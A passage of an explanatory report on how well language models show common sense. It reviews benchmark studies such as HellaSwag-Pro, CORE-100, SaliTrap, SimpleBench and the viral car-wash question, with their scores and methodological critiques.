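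Cohn and Hernández-Orallo also give an example in which exposure didn't help. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, what "it" means in a sentence saying that the trophy wouldn't fit in the case because "it was too small". ChatGPT answered that "it" was the trophy, because the trophy was the subject of the sentence. Many web pages contain Levesque's example, but Cohn and Hernández-Orallo note that the pages usually don't give the answer.

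In *WinoWhat*, Ine Gevers, Walter Daelemans and two colleagues looked for contamination more systematically by matching WinoGrande questions against models' training data. They found that memorisation had a minimal effect on performance.

Chizhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about HellaSwag. They argue that a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without the passage can't be recalling the right one. The argument is convincing for the weakest models in their study, which were wrong on more than half of the questions they answered the same way both times. It is less convincing for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the endings, OLMo chose the right ending both times on 64% of questions and the same wrong ending on 9%, and memorisation could account for some of those right answers.

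Artifacts therefore look like a bigger problem than contamination for the open models in these studies. That may not be true of newer commercial models, whose developers have had years to collect web pages that discuss the benchmarks.

### Asking the same thing differently

A model that understands a situation should give the same answer when the situation is reworded. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers and colleagues paraphrased all 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, and every model they tested did significantly worse on the new versions. Memorisation had little effect, so sensitivity to the wording is the more likely explanation. But a paraphrase can also be harder to read, so the drop doesn't necessarily measure a lack of common sense.

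The largest study of this kind is by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*. They took 1,600 questions from HellaSwag and from a Chinese benchmark that they had built on the same model, and made seven variants of each, for a total of 11,200. With the woman and the barbell, the variants work like this:

- Describe the scene in different words.
- Say that she lifts the weight over her head, and ask what happened before.
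- Ask why she lifted it.
- Shuffle the sentences and ask for the right order.
- Have her change her mind, so that a different ending becomes correct.
- Ask what she will *not* do.
- Have her postpone the workout because she forgot her gloves, so that the correct choice is "none of the above".

| | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
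| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% |

All 41 models in the study did worse on the variants than on the originals, while people did about equally well on both. Larger models scored higher, but their scores didn't consistently drop less.

Rewording the scene caused little trouble. The questions with "not" were by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the models were systematically choosing wrong answers. Most likely they still chose the ordinary ending, that she lifts the weight, after the question had ruled it out. This fits Marcus and Davis's objection that models follow familiar patterns of words.

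Negation was still a problem in a more recent study. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) asked models whether both, either or neither of two statements were plausible. The models, some of them specialised for reasoning, did reasonably well with "both" and moderately well with "either", but much worse with "neither".

The drops in HellaSwag-Pro partly reflect how Li and colleagues ran the test. They scored the open models by the probabilities of the options, so the models couldn't reason before answering. When the models were given three worked examples and reasoned in English first, their average accuracy on the variants rose from 44.8% to 65.5%. Some variants are also odd. In the published example where the woman changes her mind about lifting the barbell, the official answer appears to be that she "swings and lands in her arms". But people score high on the test, which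 suggests that most questions have a clear answer, so bad questions can't explain the whole gap.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

A flawed benchmark could still be useful if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Psychologists call this criterion validity. A driving test has criterion validity if people who get high marks go on to drive well.

Gevers and Daelemans tested this in August 2026 with 23 open models from six families: Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and their families dated from 2022 to 2024. Each model took four kinds of test:

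- four commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA
- a reworked version of each: WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, a filtered Social IQA and a paraphrased Physical IQA
- three control tests of grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science
- eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes

They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of *n* models, and there are no ties, the formula is:

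ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on a benchmark, and on another task the top two swap places, as do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one position, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The four original benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of about 0.92. But their average correlations with the eight other tasks were only 0.28 for Social IQA, 0.34 for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and 0.38 for Physical IQA. A model's position typically changed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with 7.7 places if 23 models were shuffled at random.

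Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to the best models for each task. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. One shared model gives 1/5, or 0.2. The highest average was 0.25, for WinoGrande, so someone who chose three models by benchmark score would usually have found about one of the three best for the task.

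### Predicting a family of models from the others

Even a high correlation might only show that larger models are better at everything. Models from the same family also share training data and methods, so they tend to resemble one another. Gevers and Daelemans dealt with both problems by using a leave-one-family-out test:

1. Set aside all the models from one family, such as the five Qwen models.
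2. Using the other five families, fit a formula that predicts a model's score on a task from its size and its control scores.
3. Fit a second formula that also uses its commonsense benchmark scores.
4. Use both formulas to predict the scores of the family set aside.
5. Repeat this for every family, and compare how accurate the two formulas were across all 23 models.

They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the models' average score, and negative for worse predictions.

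| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Did commonsense scores help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes (R² of 0.48) |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | 100 | Yes (0.45) |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Somewhat (0.24) |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Somewhat |
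| Implicature | What a speaker implies | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| SARC7 | What type of sarcasm a remark is | 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

Adding the commonsense scores to size and control scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. The commonsense benchmarks therefore contain some information about these two tasks that size and the control tests don't provide.

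It is less clear that this information is about common sense. The controls included college mathematics and graduate-level science, which may have been too hard to distinguish between the smaller models. In that case, the commonsense benchmarks might have predicted better because they measured general ability better. In a separate analysis, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted each correlation for size, family and control scores, and none remained statistically significant. But that analysis included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

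The benchmarks' subjects didn't help much either in predicting which tasks their scores would correlate with. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, its scores should have predicted performance better on tasks about beliefs and feelings than on tasks about physical events. Overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks on the same subject than with tasks on different subjects.

Some of the failures may be due to the tasks themselves. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and no benchmark could predict such a noisy score well. Noise can't explain the results on Implicature, where several correlations were significantly negative, meaning that models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse.

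### What a ranking establishes

Defenders of the old benchmarks can argue that the flaws affect every model, so the scores still rank models roughly correctly. The study partly supports this argument, since GoldenSwag and the reworked versions of Social IQA and Physical IQA ranked the models much as the originals did. A developer who only wants to know which of two very different models does better on HellaSwag gains little by switching to GoldenSwag.

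Only WinoWhat ranked the models differently from its original, WinoGrande, and its correlation with False Beliefs was lower, at 0.35 compared with 0.88. Fixing the errors in a benchmark makes its scores easier to interpret, but none of the four reworked benchmarks was reliably better than its original at predicting the other tasks.

A stable ranking doesn't show what a test measures. Ranking schoolchildren by shoe size would give roughly the same order as ranking them by reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Carefully remeasuring their feet would hardly change the order, but shoe size still wouldn't measure reading ability. Among models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, differences in size and general quality could similarly keep the rankings stable whether or not the questions test common sense.

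Ranking models also doesn't show how much ability the best one has. On the variants in HellaSwag-Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all stayed well ahead of the open models but lost between 14 and 20 points. A buyer choosing among the three could use their ranking, but the lost points are more relevant to whether any of them had a person's grasp of everyday situations.

Rankings are least useful for the strongest systems of 2026, because their scores on these benchmarks are too close to the maximum to distinguish them. Gevers and Daelemans tested no models this strong, and they scored every answer by its probability, without letting the models reason first. Their results are good evidence against choosing a small open model by its HellaSwag score, but they don't show how much common sense the leading systems have.

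## Whether models use facts that the question leaves out

The older benchmarks describe a scene and test whether models can infer what follows. But people who ask for advice often leave out what they expect others to know, as writers do. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses 400 requests for help to test whether models can work out what is missing. For instance, a refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning their legal status, which limits their options. An unstated fact that determines the right answer is called a hidden constraint.

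### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Critics such as Gary Marcus expect this kind of mistake from systems that follow familiar patterns of words, since short distances are usually associated with walking.

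The question spread quickly, and people who tried it got conflicting results. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested it more carefully through Opper, which gives access to models from many companies. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

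| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4.1 with reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4), DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

A single right answer was weak evidence. Perplexity's Sonar was among the 11 models that answered correctly on the first run, but it justified driving by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it repeated this argument but recommended walking every time. Ten right answers are better evidence, though a model that is right 90% of the time would still get ten in a row about one time in three.

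Some people objected that humans would fail too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well. Careless clicking probably explains only some of the wrong answers, since 57% of the sample would have had to pick at random if everyone else chose driving. Many people probably made the same mistake as the models when they had, as Wunderlich put it, "two buttons and no time to think".

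### Whether the question is ambiguous

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes a dispute between sceptics, who saw the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, and defenders, who called the question unclear. The defenders have a point, because the question is odd and doesn't say where the car is. Someone who asks whether to walk seems to think walking would work, so a helpful listener may look for an interpretation in which it does, such as going to book an appointment.

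But if the car were already at the car wash, the user would need a second car to drive there. Wunderlich also found that the models justified nearly all the wrong answers by saying that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel and help the environment. These reasons had nothing to do with where the car was.

Jo tested the ambiguity more directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts. Without these facts, it recommended walking all 20 times, but it corrected itself in 95% of cases after Jo asked how the car would get washed. That question is a strong hint, but the model could evidently take the purpose of the errand into account once the prompt pointed to the car.

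Small changes in wording can have the same effect. When one poll by Opper offered "take my car" as an option instead of "drive", all six models answered correctly. "Drive" describes how a person travels, while "take my car" treats the car as something to bring. Ambiguity may explain some of the mistakes, but most look like failures to connect the errand with the car.

### How the distance and the constraint compete

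Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated how models weigh the short distance against the need for the car. They used seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They asked the question, added the word "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.3 means that the model gives walking ten times the probability of driving.

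They repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would have a negative car-wash score at every distance, whatever it recommended for the coffee shop.

| Model | Car-wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | First tested distance at which it drives to the car wash | First tested distance at which it drives for coffee |
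|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the car-wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, but didn't determine the answer. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

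GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that always chose driving, shows that a right answer can be misleading. Its score also fell with distance, but it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving was enough to change its choice. When Wunderlich had the same model give reasons for its choice, it was right only once in ten attempts.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop. Another test varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, and a fourth varied the distance to carry something heavy. The constraint had a stronger effect in these two tests, and most models answered correctly at every price or distance. So a constraint can produce reliable answers even if the model merely weighs it against other considerations. The sweeps required an immediate answer, so they measure a model's first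 reaction, which a model that reasons first might overcome.

### Removing the constraint

A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without using the fact that the car has to be there. To detect this, a tester also has to ask about a trip where walking is the right answer, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built two benchmarks of such everyday choices. HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts based on 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with a hidden constraint. (*BrainBench* (2026) has a similar question about a boat that needs repairs at a dock 100 metres away.) The 14 models tested on HOB averaged 84.2% when the constraint applied, but did much worse when the constraint was that something had to be present at the destination.

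| Hidden constraint | Example | HOB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be there | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The steps and timing must work | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

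HOB also has versions of its scenarios with the constraint removed, and models averaged only 73.9% accuracy on these. This suggested that models were often being cautious instead of reasoning about the constraint. But the two versions of a scenario differed in length by about ten words, so other changes in the text could have affected the answers.

The second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios whose two versions differ by a very small edit. In one, a couch becomes a lamp. A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't, so the sensible action reverses. Li and colleagues drafted the scenarios with Claude's help, but people decided which ones to keep:

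1. Five people from a pool of 22 trained raters chose the better action in each version. In any one round, nobody saw two versions of the same scenario.
2. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed.
3. A scenario stayed in only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version and the preferred action reversed. Li and colleagues fixed the final set before testing any models on it.

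Two probabilities summarise a model's answers. The first, pA, is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. The second, pR, is how often it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, follows from it:

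balanced accuracy = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A model that always says "drive" when the choice is between walking and driving has a pA and a pR of 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but it would score 100% on a test with only the first version. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was 91%. It never missed a constraint, but in 18% of its answers to the edited versions it acted as if a constraint were still there.

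### Ten models and the human raters

Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026. Each model ran with its developer's default reasoning settings and chose between two labelled options seven times for each version of a scenario.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 93.3% |
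| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 70.5% |

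All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the usual scoring, which counts only cases where the constraint applies, overstated every model's accuracy. It also changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first and DeepSeek R1 fifth on those cases, but on balanced accuracy Opus was fourth, behind R1.

On these scenarios, the four best models were about as selective as the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.009 higher than the raters, but that lead is far smaller than the margin of error, which puts its selectivity between 0.82 and 0.92. The margins for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the raters' score.

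The human score is inflated because the raters' own answers determined which scenarios were kept. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so their pA was at least 0.8 and their pR at most 0.2, which guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.6. Li and colleagues note that a fair comparison would need people who had no part in choosing the scenarios. Those people would probably score lower, especially if they were as hurried as Rapidata's 10,000 participants.

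The ten models still did worst when something had to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored only 47% on these questions and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving in only 46% of their answers.

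### Whether the missing fact is known

A model that ignores a constraint may not know the relevant fact, or may know it and not use it. CORE-100 tests this by stating the constraint in some prompts, such as that a couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light gray cover, made almost no difference. The models could use the fact when the prompt stated it, which shows that their errors came from failing to supply it themselves.

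Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open models represent the missing fact. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to distinguish prompts with a constraint from prompts without one. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that the models represent the constraint but often don't use it to choose an answer. However, they used an earlier version of the scenarios. Also, if the two kinds of prompt differed in wording, the classifier may have relied on that difference.

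The researchers also tried to correct wrong answers. They recorded a model's internal state after it had read a prompt that stated the constraint, then inserted that state while the model processed the prompt that omitted the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, the average log-probability advantage of the right answer over the tempting one rose from 1.4 to 7.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, it barely changed. The Qwen3-14B result shows that information about the constraint can change that model's answer. It doesn't show that the model had worked out the constraint for itself, because the inserted state came from a prompt that stated it.

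### Questions that ask for a calculation

The car-wash question at least offers the right answer as an option. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested how models respond when a request assumes that an impossible plan will work. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such requests, written in Chinese and full of numbers that suggest a calculation. One gives a worker's pace and a price for each trip, and asks how many trips the worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, although the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam from the day before yesterday.

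An answer counted as right only if it pointed out the problem early and didn't then do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%, with MiniMax M2.7 lowest at 8.8%. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, the tendency to act on prominent details and overlook what the task requires.

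These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept only requests that at least one strong model had already failed. They used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find those requests, then included all four in the test. SaliTrap also has no matching requests in which the plan would work, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

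SaliTrap still reveals a weakness that CORE-100 doesn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided the trap in only 14.4% of SaliTrap requests. One likely reason is that CORE-100's choice between two actions prompts a model to compare what each would achieve, while SaliTrap's request for a total cost doesn't prompt it to question the plan.

Some responses mentioned the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its responses, more often than it avoided the trap. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked each model separately whether the underlying fact was true. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw this as evidence that the original request suppresses knowledge the models have. But the test left out responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 59.7% of DeepSeek-R1's responses.

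### What better instructions can fix

Jo changed the distance in the car-wash prompt to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several additions. The most useful addition was an instruction to describe the situation, task, action and result, a method for answering job interview questions known as STAR.

| Added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
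| Nothing | 0 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The adviser role and facts about the user and the parked car | 6 |
| The adviser role and STAR | 17 |
| The adviser role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

STAR helped more than the facts did, apparently because it made the model write down the goal before choosing. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

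The improvement depended on the surrounding prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 attempts with STAR in a ten-line prompt, but when the same method was part of the 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching app, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

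Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which lead the model to state a conclusion before reasoning. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

Jo never asked about a trip where walking was the right choice, so these results can't show whether STAR made the model more selective. Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test whether three other prompts made four models more selective. The prompts told the models to think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, the only clear improvement among the 12 combinations of prompt and model.

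Another prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model was still right when the constraint applied, but it applied the constraint much more often when it was absent. The usual scoring would have missed this failure. A prompt from Wu and colleagues, which told models to check first whether the plan was physically possible, may have the same problem. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, but the test included no workable plans for comparison, so it is unknown how many of those the prompt would have made the models reject.

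It is also unclear how much it helps models to reason for longer. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models failing the car-wash question were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's test offers some support for this, since Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice.

Li, Krishnan and Padman reported that reasoning seriously hurt performance. With reasoning switched on, four models correctly answered no more than 22% of the questions without a constraint. That figure is doubtful because an AI model graded the answers. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told a grading model about the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. When they had a program read each choice directly, asking models to think step by step changed selectivity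 by only about 0.01.

### Results on newer models

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that people could no longer trick models with the car-wash question because it had spread online: "It's been learned." Later polls don't support this. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll from June 2026 or earlier, 36 models answered "walk" and 13 answered "drive". The 13 included Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "walk".

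Three of the 13 models that correctly chose driving gave poor reasons. GPT-5.4 pro, for example, wrote that walking 50 metres would be "unnecessarily time-consuming and physically demanding". The other ten, out of 49 models in total, chose driving because the car had to be there.

Each model gave only one answer per poll, and answers changed from poll to poll. Claude Opus 4.6 had been right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but in this poll it recommended walking to avoid wear on the engine. It recommended driving in Opper's smaller poll of six models. GPT-5.5 recommended walking again in one four-model poll and driving in another. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in any of these tests, recommended walking in the second of those four-model polls. One answer can't show how often it would do so, and none of the tests covers the leading models of December 2026.

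## Whether failures on easy questions are disappearing

Scott Alexander thinks failures on easy questions tend to disappear within a year or two, while Gary Marcus expects critics to keep finding new ones. Both could be right, since a model can make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still make some that look absurd. One question about a car wash can't show whether these mistakes are becoming rarer. That requires testing models from different years on many easy questions, with several attempts at each.

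### SimpleBench

The longest record comes from SimpleBench, a 2024 benchmark designed to be fairly easy for people but not for the models of the time. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes it as 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some with deliberately misleading wording. Each question has six options, so guessing scores about 17%. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question.

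| | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 83.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 86.6% |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 come from the official SimpleBench leaderboard. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reported the next two scores in June 2026. The GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page where the browser company Tabbit copied the leaderboard on 8 September. Tabbit later marked its figures as unverified because it couldn't recheck them against the original.

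GPT-4o did hardly better than guessing, and GPT-4o mini did worse than guessing, at 10.7%, so it must have favored the wrong options. Two years later, the best models had caught up with the human baseline. When Claude Fable 5 was the top model, at 81.9%, the SimpleBench team wrote that people outperformed every model they had tested. The claim that models have since surpassed people therefore depends on Tabbit's unverified figures.

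Even if those figures are right, they don't establish that models have overtaken people. According to Tabbit, the nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five points either way, even if all nine were equally good, so the 2.9-point lead is well within it.

The standard prompt may also help the models. It describes them as experts at reasoning who always pick "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint when a question looks like an arithmetic problem but isn't one. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually include such a hint.

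### BrainBench

*BrainBench*, which Yuzhe Tang of the Georgia Institute of Technology published in March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories, each a type of trap. In one question, someone whose internet is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. In another, someone with a dead car battery asks whether to drive to the parts shop.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models, at 80.3%. OpenAI's models also improved, from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for the newer GPT-5.4. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, with an average score of 95%. The hardest were questions where an object has to be at the destination and questions where the observer couldn't see the thing in question, both averaging 40%.

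Tang designed BrainBench's questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test them on people, and lists this as a limitation. The limitation is serious because more than a quarter of the 10,000 people who answered the car-wash question got it wrong, and BrainBench includes a similar question about returning a rental car. No model ever gave the official answer to three of the BrainBench questions. The models may have real blind spots there, or the official answers may be disputable, and it is hard to tell which without a human baseline.

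With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every run for 74% of the questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it reports 300 answers per model, which works out to three. If the answers had been independent, each with an 80.3% chance of being right, the model would have got all three right on only 52% of the questions. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated on particular questions, and asking again would seldom have helped.

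### How Google made Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), gave 18 recent models 544 short prompts, 316 of which include a picture. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Another is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

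The group, all of whom work at Google, built the benchmark in six steps:

1. They collected simple questions that AI models had got wrong, many of them from social media, and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds. These included counting objects, obeying an instruction not to do something, and recognising sarcasm.
2. They wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple, need no expertise, and make a failure look absurd. This gave 321 seeds.
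3. They wrote four variants of each seed, with different names, clause order or picture details but the same underlying task. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. They managed this for 315 seeds.
4. Four people answered each seed without any tools except pen and paper or a plain notepad. The group dropped the 64 families (a seed and its variants) whose seed fewer than three people had answered correctly.
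5. They checked the rest and dropped another 115 families because of ambiguous prompts, wrong official answers, grading trouble or variants that changed the task.
6. They removed one variant from each family. This was one that the check had flagged or, failing that, the one that models found easiest.

The result was 136 families of four prompts each. The group published 28 and kept the other 108 private so that developers can't train on them.

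### The score for a family

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also tested whether it is right every time. They had each model answer each prompt six times and counted the right answers, *c*. From this count they estimated pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4, the chance that all four are right.

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

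pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six. If five of the six are right, five of those 15 choices leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15.

| Right answers out of six | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.7% |
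| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The main score, family pass^4, multiplies together the pass^4 scores of a family's four prompts. It estimates the chance of getting all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family gets 33.3%.

Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model's mistakes are independent and it has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it has an 88.5% chance (0.97⁴) of getting four different prompts all right and a 61.4% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting 16 all right.

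The top five models averaged 96.9% on single attempts and 85.8% on family pass^4. The 85.8% is much closer to 88.5% than to 61.4% because a model usually gives the same answer, right or wrong, when a prompt is repeated. Requiring four right answers to one prompt lowered the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. Most of the drop to 85.8% came from requiring the model to answer all four versions of the question correctly.

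### What the 18 models got wrong

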